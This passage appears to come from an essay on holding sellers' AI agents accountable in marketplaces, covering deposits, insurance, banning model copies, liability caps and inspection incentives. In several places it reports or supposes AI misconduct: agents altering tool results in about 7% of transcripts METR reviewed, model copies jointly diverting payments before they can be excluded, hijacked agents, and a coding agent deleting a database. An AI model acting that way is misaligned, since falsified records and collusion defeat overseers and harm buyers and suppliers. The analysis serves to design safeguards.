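Insurance is another possibility. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring assets or insurance can improve decisions about risky activities but may wrongly exclude people with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, but less careful otherwise. An insurer could probably check whether a seller had capped its agent's refunds, but would find it harder to judge the agent's instructions. Covering the seller's own thefts would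 be unwise, so insurance is better suited to hijackings.

### A deposit that pays out automatically

Someone has to decide when a seller forfeits its deposit, and the party with the most to lose may hold the evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to address this. A company that provides an agent makes specific promises about what it will do, for example that it will email only people on a given list. The company backs these promises with a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. Software records each action the agent takes through its tools and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, which would reveal any later change.

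A user who suspects that the agent broke a promise posts a bond and makes a claim. The provider then has three days to give the record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, doesn't match its fingerprint or doesn't arrive, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit. If the claim fails, the provider keeps the user's bond. The provider also pays if the user tricked the agent into breaking the promise, because Hua and colleagues think an agent should follow its policies whatever anyone tells it.

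The fingerprints matter because agents may tamper with the evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned.

On three sets of test tasks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Detection rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and other security details in a structured form instead of in ordinary conversation. At the lower detection rate, a forfeit of about 57% of the gain from a violation would be enough to deter it if users reported every violation. If they noticed only one in ten, the forfeit would have to be nearly 15 times the gain. Users also need a reason not to file claims at random. If 6.7% of unfounded claims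 succeeded, the bond would have to exceed about 7% of the payment.

In one of Hua and colleagues' illustrations, the deposit covers ten payments. An eleventh successful claim would go unpaid until the provider added money, so a provider that intended to leave would lose nothing more by breaking further promises. The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software correctly, which a dishonest provider might not do. For refunds, a marketplace could avoid that weakness by using its own records, since every refund passes through its systems.

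### Excluding every copy of a model

If 400 sellers' agents run on the same model, a fault in the model may affect them all, which makes it easier to find. Suppose the fault causes 1% of refunds to go to the wrong person, and inspectors recognise every such refund they examine. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the marketplace must inspect 299 refunds across all 400 agents, fewer than one per agent.

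One fraudulent refund doesn't show that the model is to blame. If one operator in 100 is dishonest, the marketplace should expect about four of the 400 sellers to steal even if the model is not at fault. Twenty dishonest sellers would be a good reason to suspect the model, or a tool or set of instructions that many of them share.

Threatening to exclude one agent is a weak deterrent if the agent mainly wants certain outcomes and expects its copies to keep pursuing them. Threatening to exclude all 400 copies puts far more of what it wants at risk. But copies that reason alike could all wait for the same opportunity without ever communicating. If each diverted a $10,000 payment on the same afternoon, they would take $4 million before the marketplace could exclude any of them. Holding large payments for three days would protect against this better than the threat of exclusion.

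A ban on the model would also punish hundreds of honest sellers for something they didn't do and may have had no way to prevent. A dishonest seller might need only an afternoon to switch to another model, or could lie about which model it was using. A developer could get a competitor's model banned by running a few dishonest agents on it.

The developer would probably lose the most from a ban, and it is also best placed to fix the fault. The marketplace could therefore start by lowering the limits for every agent built on the model and sending its evidence to the developer. It could reserve a ban for faults the developer fails to fix.

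### Who answers for an agent by contract and law

A seller that loses money because of a faulty model may recover little of it from the developer. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A seller that pays $50 a month could recover at most $600 of a $30,000 loss, unless an exception applied. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but Hua and colleagues note that this was only goodwill.

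These caps limit what a developer owes its own customer. They don't settle what the seller owes the marketplace, or what either owes a supplier whose payment went missing. As a condition of access, Amazon requires sellers' agents to follow its policy and stop when asked, but this doesn't determine who pays for any damage.

The general legal position is less settled. Lawyers call the person who gives the instructions the principal and the software the agent, but Loosemore warns that these words don't make the software a legal person or determine who pays when something goes wrong. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three possible arrangements: the operator or creator could bear full liability, every agent could carry insurance, or agents could post a stake that pays for any damage. It considers the first closest to existing law, but objects that operators would restrict their agents tightly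 to protect themselves. A platform worried about theft might welcome those restrictions. The paper recommends starting with operator liability and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes.

Penalties are especially hard to assign when an agent has been hijacked, because the hijacker has usually disappeared. The seller may have taken reasonable care, the developer may have had no reliable way to prevent the attack, and the marketplace let the agent in. One could reasonably argue for making any of these three pay, and the answer might differ between countries.

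The marketplace can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its terms of service who pays for a loss. It could, for example, take the first $1,170 of any loss from the seller's deposit, whatever the cause, and cover the rest itself if the seller had followed its security rules. These terms would bind only the sellers who had agreed to them, and the marketplace still couldn't collect more than those sellers had. It would also need to know who they were, which verified identities would help establish.

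### The marketplace's own incentives

The marketplace earns money from the agents it admits and spends money to inspect them, so it may prefer not to inspect them thoroughly. With the earlier figures, a $100 inspection pays for itself only if at least 2% of payments are diverted. But that assumes the marketplace bears the whole loss from a diversion it misses. If suppliers bear nine-tenths of the loss, inspection is worthwhile to the marketplace only when at least 20% of payments are diverted. Unless the marketplace has committed to inspecting more, diversions could rise to that level before it has a financial reason to inspect.

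If the marketplace guaranteed to repay victims in full, it would bear the whole loss, so it would again have a reason to inspect once 2% of payments were crooked. If honest sellers also covered $80 of every $100 spent on inspections, that threshold would fall to 0.4%. It may be cheaper for sellers to pay for inspections than for everyone to post deposits large enough to make up for a lack of inspections.

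Checks deter theft only if sellers believe that the marketplace will carry them out properly and act on the results. Acting on them can be the harder promise to keep, because expelling a large seller can lose the marketplace far more than the $100 it saves by skipping an inspection. Suppose a seller brings in $20,000 a year in commission and its agent steals $300. After repaying the victims, the marketplace would be $20,000 better off in the first year if it quietly kept the seller than if it expelled it. If sellers expect this, the threat of exclusion will deter only the small ones. The marketplace could make its promise more believable by letting an outside verifier decide when a seller forfeits its deposit, as in Hua and colleagues' system.

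Paying inspectors for each theft they catch, in order to keep them working, can lead to more thefts. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows that in a version of the inspection game where the inspector commits to a policy first, a stronger incentive to enforce the law leads to more violations.

For example, suppose the marketplace's inspection team sets the inspection rate, pays for inspections from its own budget and receives a $1,000 bonus for each diversion it catches. With a $40,000 penalty, inspecting 41% of payments would deter diversion, so the team would spend $41 a payment and earn no bonuses. If it announced a rate of 39%, diversion would be slightly profitable. Agents that cared only about money would then divert every payment, and the team would earn $195 a payment in bonuses and spend $39.

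The marketplace should therefore set the inspection rate itself and pay inspectors for meeting it. It could test their work by planting fake violations and counting how many they report. Inspectors could also take bribes from the sellers they inspect. Agarwal and colleagues mention an older proposal to pay enforcers well enough that colluding with offenders isn't worth the risk.

Where the money from penalties goes also affects the marketplace's incentives. If the marketplace keeps non-refundable entry fees, it earns another fee each time a banned thief comes back. If it keeps forfeited deposits, it gains from accusing honest sellers. It avoids both incentives if it returns deposits to honest sellers when they leave and uses forfeited ones only to repay victims.
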